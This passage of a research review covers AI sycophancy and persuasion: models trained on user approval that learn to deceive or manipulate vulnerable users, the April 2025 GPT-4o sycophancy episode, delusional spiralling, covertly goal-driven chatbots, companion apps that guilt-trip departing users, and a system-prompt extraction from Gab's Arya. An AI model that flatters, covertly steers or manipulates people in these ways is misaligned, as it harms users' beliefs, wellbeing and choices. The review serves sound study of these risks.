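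The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having GPT-4o mini remove problematic conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even in models that had learned to encourage every user. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions contained no sign of a vulnerable user. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the harmful conversations much safer.

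Williams and colleagues also let some models write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. The researchers interpret this cautiously, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers reply that their result requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful answers, which seems a fair assumption about any very large group. They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

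### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About six months later, OpenAI trained a model with hundreds of millions of users partly on real users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

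OpenAI ran its usual tests before the launch. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, which it now says was the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also used as a reward. A model that has learned to please people will do well on that measure.

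The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as a reason to hold a model back.

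This is evidence from real users, which Williams and colleagues lacked, and it fits their warning about in-the-moment feedback. But adding the thumbs data was only one of several changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal. Its account also doesn't mention the model targeting vulnerable users, which would have been harder to spot than flattery of everybody.

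### Is feedback the only stage that matters?

Models also learn by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to make example answers more probable, without any reward. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compared the two kinds of training by how much the resulting texts persuaded people.

The researchers began with a small Llama model that someone had altered to refuse less. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which takes pairs of arguments for the same claim and makes the model more likely to produce the one that had changed more minds. In all, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny,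 and gave their opinion before and after each text.

| Text | Average change in attitude (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then trained on preferences | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 with a persuasive prompt | 0.055 |

Imitating persuasive arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, while preference training added only 0.03. But in the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation hardly helped, while a reward model built to predict persuasion helped a good deal.

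The two results may be compatible. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably writes poor arguments about the penny, so it could learn a lot from examples of good ones. The pairs for the preference stage came from the same collection of arguments, so they may have added little. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the preference effect runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. GPT-4 also did no better than a neutral text, which differs from the results of most other studies and suggests that short, static texts gave any model little chance to persuade.

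Imitation can also produce sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to make five models warmer, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. The warm versions' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and accuracy fell most when users expressed vulnerability. The comparison covered more than 400,000 responses on subjects such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

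The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* includes checks that the training hadn't simply damaged the models. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on two standard tests and refused harmful requests about as often. Models trained to be colder kept their accuracy or improved. A developer could therefore make a model sycophantic without approval data, just by training it on examples of a friendly manner. Approval still matters, though, because it is a large part of why companies want friendly models.

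### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Aaron Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 50–70% of responses across a range of leading models. The paper treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The newest models may well score differently, and the rate depends heavily on what a test counts as giving in to the user.

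*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their political attitudes and more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot tended to make people less certain, and sometimes less extreme. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and preferred to keep using it, although it gave them only one side of the facts.

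Frantzi and colleagues found no detectable link between flattery and how far opinions moved in the conversations about feminism they studied. But confirming what people already think differs from complimenting them, because agreement looks like a second opinion, unlike a compliment, which contains no information about feminism.

A chatbot's agreement may also affect how people treat others. A 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), found that sycophantic chatbots made people less inclined to act in others' interests and more dependent on the chatbot. Dependence matters for training because a company that tracks thumbs-up ratings and how often people return will see success on both measures.

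### How agreement comes to count as evidence

Suppose someone gives a strange idea a 1% chance of being true and mentions it to a well-informed friend. The friend would agree 80% of the time if the idea were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the friend agrees, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio, from 1:99 to 4:99, which raises the probability to about 3.9%.

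Now the same person treats a chatbot like that friend, but the chatbot always agrees. Agreement is equally likely whether the idea is true or false, so the true ratio is 1, and the person should stay at 1% however many times it agrees. Someone who multiplies by 4 each time instead gets

(1/99) × 4⁵ = 1,024/99 ≈ 10.3,

which is odds of about ten to one in favour. Five agreements have turned a 1% belief into a 91% belief.

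| Agreements | Belief if each counts as a ratio of 4 | Belief if the person allows for 60% flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 4.4% |

The last column is for a chatbot that agrees automatically 60% of the time, roughly the rate in the 2025 test, and otherwise answers like the friend. Its agreement has a ratio of 0.92/0.68, or 1.35, so it barely changes the belief of a person who allows for the flattery. Disagreement from this chatbot would be as informative as disagreement from the friend, because it never comes from flattery. Both columns treat each agreement as independent evidence, but five agreements from one source on one question are usually weaker evidence than that, even when the source is honest.

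Chandra and colleagues built a fuller model of this process, which they call delusional spiralling. A simulated user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, say that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot then receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot would report one of them at random. With a probability that the researchers vary, this one instead reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making it up if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

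The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one, because users tended to end up believing whichever opinion they happened to voice first. Even a chatbot that flattered in only 10% of its replies led significantly more users to become sure of the falsehood than an impartial one did. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also made users sure of the falsehood, but less often.

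Stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced the problem without ending it, and the model's own numbers explain why. Take a user who has come to voice the false belief every time. An impartial chatbot's reports support that belief 40% of the time, so on balance the evidence pulls the user back. A flatterer restricted to the truth can support it whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way, and the chance of this is

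1 − 0.6² = 64%.

Most of what this user now hears is true but misleading. If a chatbot limited to true statements flatters in only some replies, what the user hears points away from the truth on balance once more than about 42% of replies are flattering. If the chatbot can also invent evidence, the threshold is about 17%. Requiring true statements therefore helps a lot, but the 2025 estimate of 50–70% would be above both thresholds.

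Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot might flatter and let the user work out how often it did. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot flattered in 10–50% of replies, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial one. When it flattered more often, the user noticed and stopped listening. A flattering chatbot that could only say true things harmed this informed user more than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

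The  phrase "Ideal Bayesians" in the title is a slight overstatement. The first user reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot, so the bad outcome isn't surprising. The informed user is more interesting, but the increase in spirals for that user is often small. The simulated users also have no friends, newspapers or doctors, and they begin undecided, while most people begin by thinking an outlandish idea very unlikely. Chandra and colleagues find that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. The model does show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking.

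### Memory, warmth and agreement as settings

In these calculations, everything depends on how much weight a person gives to the chatbot's word. Morrin and colleagues propose that developers partly control that weight through features they can adjust, which they call "interaction dials". Three of them matter most here:

- Memory lets a chatbot bring back ideas from earlier conversations, so a passing thought can grow into a continuing story. It may also make the chatbot seem more reliable and more like a person.
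- Warmth may make people readier to accept what a chatbot tells them, and over time it may foster attachment.
- Agreement supplies a steady flow of apparent confirmation. A chatbot that questions the user and admits uncertainty might slow the growth of conviction.

Morrin and colleagues compare these settings to psychiatric drugs, which can change how significant things seem and how easily people revise their beliefs. They also suspect the settings affect some people more, such as those whose medication raises dopamine activity.

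All this is hypothesis, because the paper draws on other people's experiments and doesn't test the settings itself. Morrin and colleagues say it remains unknown which settings matter most. Some parts have indirect support. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreement made people more certain. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. The settings may also be less separate than the word "dial" suggests. When Ibrahim and colleagues increased warmth, accuracy fell and sycophancy rose.

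### What the case reports can show

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He eventually came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but he carried on. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports of this and similar cases. When they wrote, the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300, and reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

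Shah and Morrin describe a case in more clinical detail, with excerpts from the conversation. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing advice from a chatbot.

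A transcript like this is good evidence of what a chatbot will write to someone who is very ill. It can also establish the order of events, and here the drugs came before the long conversations. But we can't tell from it what would have happened without the chatbot. Shah and Morrin call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative and think the drugs are the more likely cause. In the excerpts, he gave the chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing treatment, so it plausibly influenced that decision, although a manic patient might well have refused anyway.

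A developing delusion could also lead someone to use a chatbot heavily. Morrin and colleagues point out that heavy use may be an early sign of a delusion, or an attempt to find reassurance once the world has begun to seem strange. They think that in most cases the chatbot probably triggers or prolongs a change in belief, or is part of the setting in which it happens, rather than being its sole cause.

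*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from people who had been through delusional spirals. Jared Moore told Stanford University (2026) that chatbots often recast users' delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismissed evidence against those thoughts. One participant died by suicide. People were included because something had gone wrong, so the dataset can't show how many others had similar conversations and came to no harm.

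No one knows how common the problem is, either. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That estimate comes from an automated analysis that wasn't peer reviewed, and some of those people would have been ill without chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users. In the simulated conversations, chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted at them.

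A better test would compare people who are alike except for the chatbot they use. Morrin and colleagues suggest recording each major change to a chatbot's settings and then looking for shifts in users' language and beliefs, as researchers have done with changes to social media feeds. The GPT-4o update was one such change, but it lasted only a few days, and the company that made it also holds the users' conversations.

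## How deployers steer a model on purpose

Some companies, political campaigns and researchers have deliberately set up chatbots to push people towards a candidate, a product or a longer conversation, whereas OpenAI didn't intend its April 2025 update to flatter people. Deployers rarely need to retrain a model to steer it this way, because they control much of the text it processes before it replies.

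### Four ways to steer

A travel company that runs a booking chatbot and earns a commission from certain hotels could steer its customers in at least four ways, and could use all of them at once.

| Means | What the company does | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Writes in the system prompt that the chatbot should mention rain whenever someone asks about camping | The remark about rain |
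| Chosen source documents | Gives the model brochures from partner hotels only | The facts in the reply and perhaps a link, but not the documents the company left out |
| Persona | Has the chatbot write as "Marta, who has lived in Lisbon for 20 years" | Marta's name and manner, with no sign that the company invented her |
| Commercial goal | Instructs the model to get people to book partner hotels | The recommendations, and a "Sponsored" label if the company adds one |

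The instruction about rain matters only when someone asks about camping, while the goal applies to every conversation. The company writes the goal in one sentence and doesn't have to work out how to achieve it, because the model produces different arguments for a honeymooner and a family of five. The company's staff may not know what those arguments are until they read the logs.

A suspicious customer can't rely on asking the chatbot for its instructions, because the company can tell it to refuse and the model can invent convincing ones. Comparing many answers works better, but most customers ask only once before booking, and the Princeton researchers needed 160 people's accounts to find a small lean in ChatGPT's answers about candidates.

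Companies often legitimately choose the documents a chatbot draws on to stop it from inventing answers. Outsiders can get some of the same control by planting text on the web for models to find. Personas are harder to defend when they supply false evidence. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. According to the forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, one account posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the accounts' tactics in what its subtitle calls a "discontinued field experiment". A reader might reasonably give extra weight to an argument from someone who has lived through the subject being discussed, but an invented survivor has no experience to justify that weight, even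 if the rest of the post is true.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how two suppliers set them up. A campaign gives Convos.ai its website, speeches, press releases and anything else the chatbot should draw on, and the company's founder says the chatbot will discuss nothing else. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains its chatbots in deep canvassing and has a second AI system check their answers for factual errors.

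Restricting the sources probably reduces invented facts, which were common in the most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 UK study, but it also makes the conversation one-sided. A voter who asks about a candidate's least popular vote will get only what the press office wrote about it, if it wrote anything.

Voters may not realise that a machine is texting them, and most states don't require campaigns to tell them. CBS News tried a demonstration bot for "Trump 2024", which had no connection with the real campaign. Its first message came from "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which many people would take to mean a person. In another demonstration, it said it was a digital assistant, but only after CBS News asked whether a campaign worker was replying. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, says his campaign did tell voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot.

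The voter also can't see what happens to the conversation afterwards. Convos.ai scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign). The campaign gets the score and can get the full transcript. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, described a woman who knew she was talking to a digital assistant. After 30 to 45 minutes, she told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. Santalucia was watching the exchange as it happened, and he doesn't say whether she knew.

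Vector says it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per 1,000 texts. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people. In the American election experiment described earlier, about one voter in 25 switched to the chatbot's candidate. At that rate, Parsi's 400 conversations would have won about 16 voters. The real number could easily be lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support the candidate. The figures from Vector and Parsi don't measure changed votes.

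Santalucia says 10–20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, compared with an average of nine minutes in the UK study, although an hour of texting can include long silences. These long conversations might explain why Vector uses deep canvassing, even though it persuaded less than a basic prompt in that study. The UK researchers paid participants, while a campaign has to hold a stranger's interest, and asking people about themselves is a good way to do it.

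### Chatbots that share their owner's politics

Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, runs a chatbot called Arya. In 2024 users got Arya to print its system prompt by asking it to repeat the text that came before their message. The prompt described Arya as unbiased and listed beliefs for it to hold, including that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged. It also instructed Arya not to print any part of the prompt.

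Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network X, and its instructions changed several times in 2025:

- In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.
- In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts.
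- In July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the line and apologised, but its explanation put the blame on other instructions, which had told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

Arya's prompt is a clear case of deliberate steering, because the owner wrote the opinions into it. It is less clear how much of Grok's behavior was intended. xAI says that its managers didn't approve the February and May changes, and it presumably didn't want a chatbot that praised Hitler. A short instruction can have effects that its writer didn't foresee, especially when the model also takes its tone from users' posts.

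Publishing the prompts helped outsiders check on xAI, but a prompt is only part of what shapes an answer. Also in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison and others noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. The system prompt contained no instruction to do that. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own to give and so looked for what its maker might think. Someone who read only the published prompt would have missed this lean towards Musk's views.

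Arya's users can probably guess its politics, and many chose it for that reason. But X shows Grok's answers to people who never chose a political chatbot. We know little about how either chatbot affects its users' opinions. The closest evidence is Shu and colleagues' experiment on historical summaries, in which summaries from a model instructed to adopt liberal or conservative opinions moved readers slightly in those directions.

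### Goodbyes in companion apps

A company can also steer people towards using its product for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. The chatbot answered roughly 40% of the farewells with an emotional tactic. Some replies made the user feel guilty for going. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photo the chatbot could show them, and some described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

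The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, presumably from a low base, since most people stop typing at that point. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Participants also found these replies more manipulative and were more inclined to give up the app, so a company that used the tactics could lose customers while its daily usage figures improved.

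Guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye is a better example of manipulation than most political chatbots provide, because the user has already decided to leave and the guilt trip gives them no reason to stay. It is less certain that companies do this on purpose, because an audit of replies can't show what produced them. A company might have written the tactic into the system prompt or trained the model on how long people stay, or the model might have picked up clingy farewells from romantic fiction. One of the six apps audited, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companies can avoid them.

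### How much the hidden goal does by itself

Outsiders usually can't see the instructions a company gives its model, so researchers have run experiments with instructions they wrote themselves. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or, in the emotional scenarios, blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again.

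One group of participants had a chatbot whose only aim was to help them. A second group's chatbot had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. A third group's chatbot had the same hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option (money) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
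| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two money figures. The effect size of 0.68 that the paper reports for this comparison fits the figures in the table.)

Giving the chatbot a hidden goal made a large difference, but adding tactics had no further detectable effect. With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a 10-point difference between the two manipulative chatbots. The tactics may have made the money chatbot easier to see through. Of the people who talked to the version with tactics, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% for the version with only a goal, but that is roughly eleven people against five. The participants also had no money at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than real buyers would.

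Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of the same idea, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About two-thirds discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of swaying them in one direction. The rest read cards with arguments that leaned the same way, so the study measures the chatbot's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

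The researchers wrote two kinds of system prompt. One instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics to reach its goal. The other gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent information. A second model then checked the replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and maligning other people.

With the instruction to manipulate, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of these tactics. Without it, 8.8% did. The lower figure doesn't describe Gemini's everyday behaviour, because the model still had a covert goal. But it does mean that a deployer who asks only for a result, and even forbids deception, will get some manipulation. Each conversation had at least five replies. If tactics turned up independently at a rate of 8.8%, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

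1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 37%.

The real figure is probably lower, since tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

Using more tactics didn't reliably make the chatbot more successful. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the instruction to manipulate made the chatbot better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing one or at getting people to invest a bonus payment. On supplements, the instruction made people more likely to change sides. Without the instruction, the chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

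Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in those where it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. A chatbot may well appeal to guilt after other tactics have failed, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

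Both experiments suggest that a model's goal accounts for much of its influence on people. A model with the goal of persuading people to invest in a risky fund can talk mainly about the fund's best years, and that kind of selection wasn't among the eight tactics. So a company that tests its chatbot by counting manipulative tactics could give it a good score even if it steers people as much as a chatbot that constantly uses guilt trips.

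### Selling books by neglecting the others

Selection of this kind is easier to measure in a shop, where researchers can compare what a chatbot writes about each product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five current models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

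| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

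Talking to a chatbot had little effect by itself on how often people chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled the rate. The five models were about equally effective. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though most of those who did could identify the promoted book.

The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book enthusiastically, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the praise mattered. Success was most strongly associated with how the chatbots treated the other books. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add doubts and warnings to a book that wasn't sponsored, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare. The tactics varied between conversations and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so some customers may have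 prompted more hedging and also been easier to persuade.

The chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers instructed them to be subtle. The share of customers who chose a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points, largely because the chatbots no longer neglected the other books so obviously. But that share was still 13.8 points higher than with a chatbot that only put sponsored books first, a difference of about one customer in seven. Among customers of the subtle chatbots, 14.6% reported bias.

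The labels and the warning reduced the effect of the instruction to persuade by only about a sixth, which could be chance. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested against political chatbots worked better, perhaps because it explained how a model can mislead. A "Sponsored" label marks a product but doesn't explain that the advice about the other products is slanted too. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on different people, so the comparison between them is a little less secure than the others.

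After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots had really convinced them. But between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most people evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked, and choices people don't care about are easy to steer. People might be much harder to influence when choosing a pension or a surgeon, although they would also know less about the alternatives.

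### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people came to the chatbot with the very decision it was trying to influence. The owner of a general-purpose chatbot who wanted to change people's politics would have to wait for the subject to come up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far such an owner would get. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

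- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally.
- Another used the same chatbot without that modification.
- The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponded to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponded to 21 percentage points on the same question.

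Because the open conversation had a large effect, the small effect can't be explained by unusually stubborn participants or by a policy on which people refuse to change their minds. Kalla also doesn't think that models argue badly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

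Unlike ordinary life, a laboratory experiment brings people to the topic, keeps them on it for some minutes and usually has them give their opinion straight afterwards. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The result of Parsi's campaign is consistent with this, since about 98% of the people it texted never had a conversation with the chatbot.

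But 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never brought up the policy, and it can arise in different ways. Everybody might have moved a tiny amount. Or covert arguments might have worked exactly as well as the open conversation but reached only a few people, because

0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9%.

If one participant in eleven had a real discussion of the policy and moved by 0.36 standard deviations, while the others never mentioned it, the average would be the same. The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of what an owner would gain by slanting a general-purpose chatbot on one policy, but a poor one of how persuasive a covert argument is to someone who hears it. The timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came at the end. Some covert arguments could have been weeks old by then, and opinions changed by chatbots tend to drift back.

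The covert effect could also be zero, or somewhat larger than estimated. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow it. Even at the top of that range, about 0.12, eight weeks of covert argument would have a third of the effect of one open conversation. For a chatbot with 100 million users, one percentage point is still a million people, which could matter in an election if the effect is real and the chatbot's owner is willing to risk discovery.

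Others had reached a similar view before Kalla published his results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people but thinks that turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, pointing out that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to very persuasive models. He says we should therefore be able to see these models working, but he finds no evidence that they are outside studies. Kalla's experiment supports him on politics. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than the experiment, because deployers who steer people covertly won't advertise it, and most of the book buyers who met a persuasive chatbot noticed nothing.

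Kalla's result also doesn't carry over to shopping. Kalla tested a single economic policy on which people already had a view. The book buyers had no settled opinion and asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot could start steering with its first reply. The same may be true of political questions that people haven't thought about, such as whom to choose for county judge.

Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant, especially one that remembers them. Small shifts might add up over that time, or fade quickly. An average can also hide harm to a few people, such as the 2% of users whom models learned to manipulate in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If covert arguments moved 2% of people by a full standard deviation and left the others alone, the average would change by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for an experiment of this size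 to detect.

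## How a belief passes from a model to many people and back

Kalla's experiment measured how much a covertly slanted chatbot changed its users' views, but not what those users later told their friends or posted online, where developers collect text to train later models. In principle, a belief could pass from a web page into a model, from the model's answer to a user, and from the user's posts back to the web. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have followed a single belief through all of them.

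### One claim on its way round

One example is Russia's false claim that the United States develops biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, which researchers have looked for at several points in its spread. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, published an article promoting the claim in January 2023. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, saved the article at least 17 times that year. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, then gave the article's opening sentence to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without post-training. The model continued the article almost word for word, so the article was very probably in its training data.

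A model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat the article's claim when someone asks about the laboratories. The training text presumably included rebuttals too, and post-training may favour them.

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up the claim after training. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots very specific questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). In 20 answers, the chatbots cited the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites.

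The evidence for the next two steps comes from studies of other claims. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, but no experiment has tested how ordinary answers about the laboratories affect belief. Nobody has counted how many users then post the claim, either. The mock social media posts in the experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more reluctant to post a false theory than to believe it.

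A belief's return to the web is easier to observe, because copied text can be traced. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that linked to Pravda sites. Such links may help propaganda enter models through a more respectable source.

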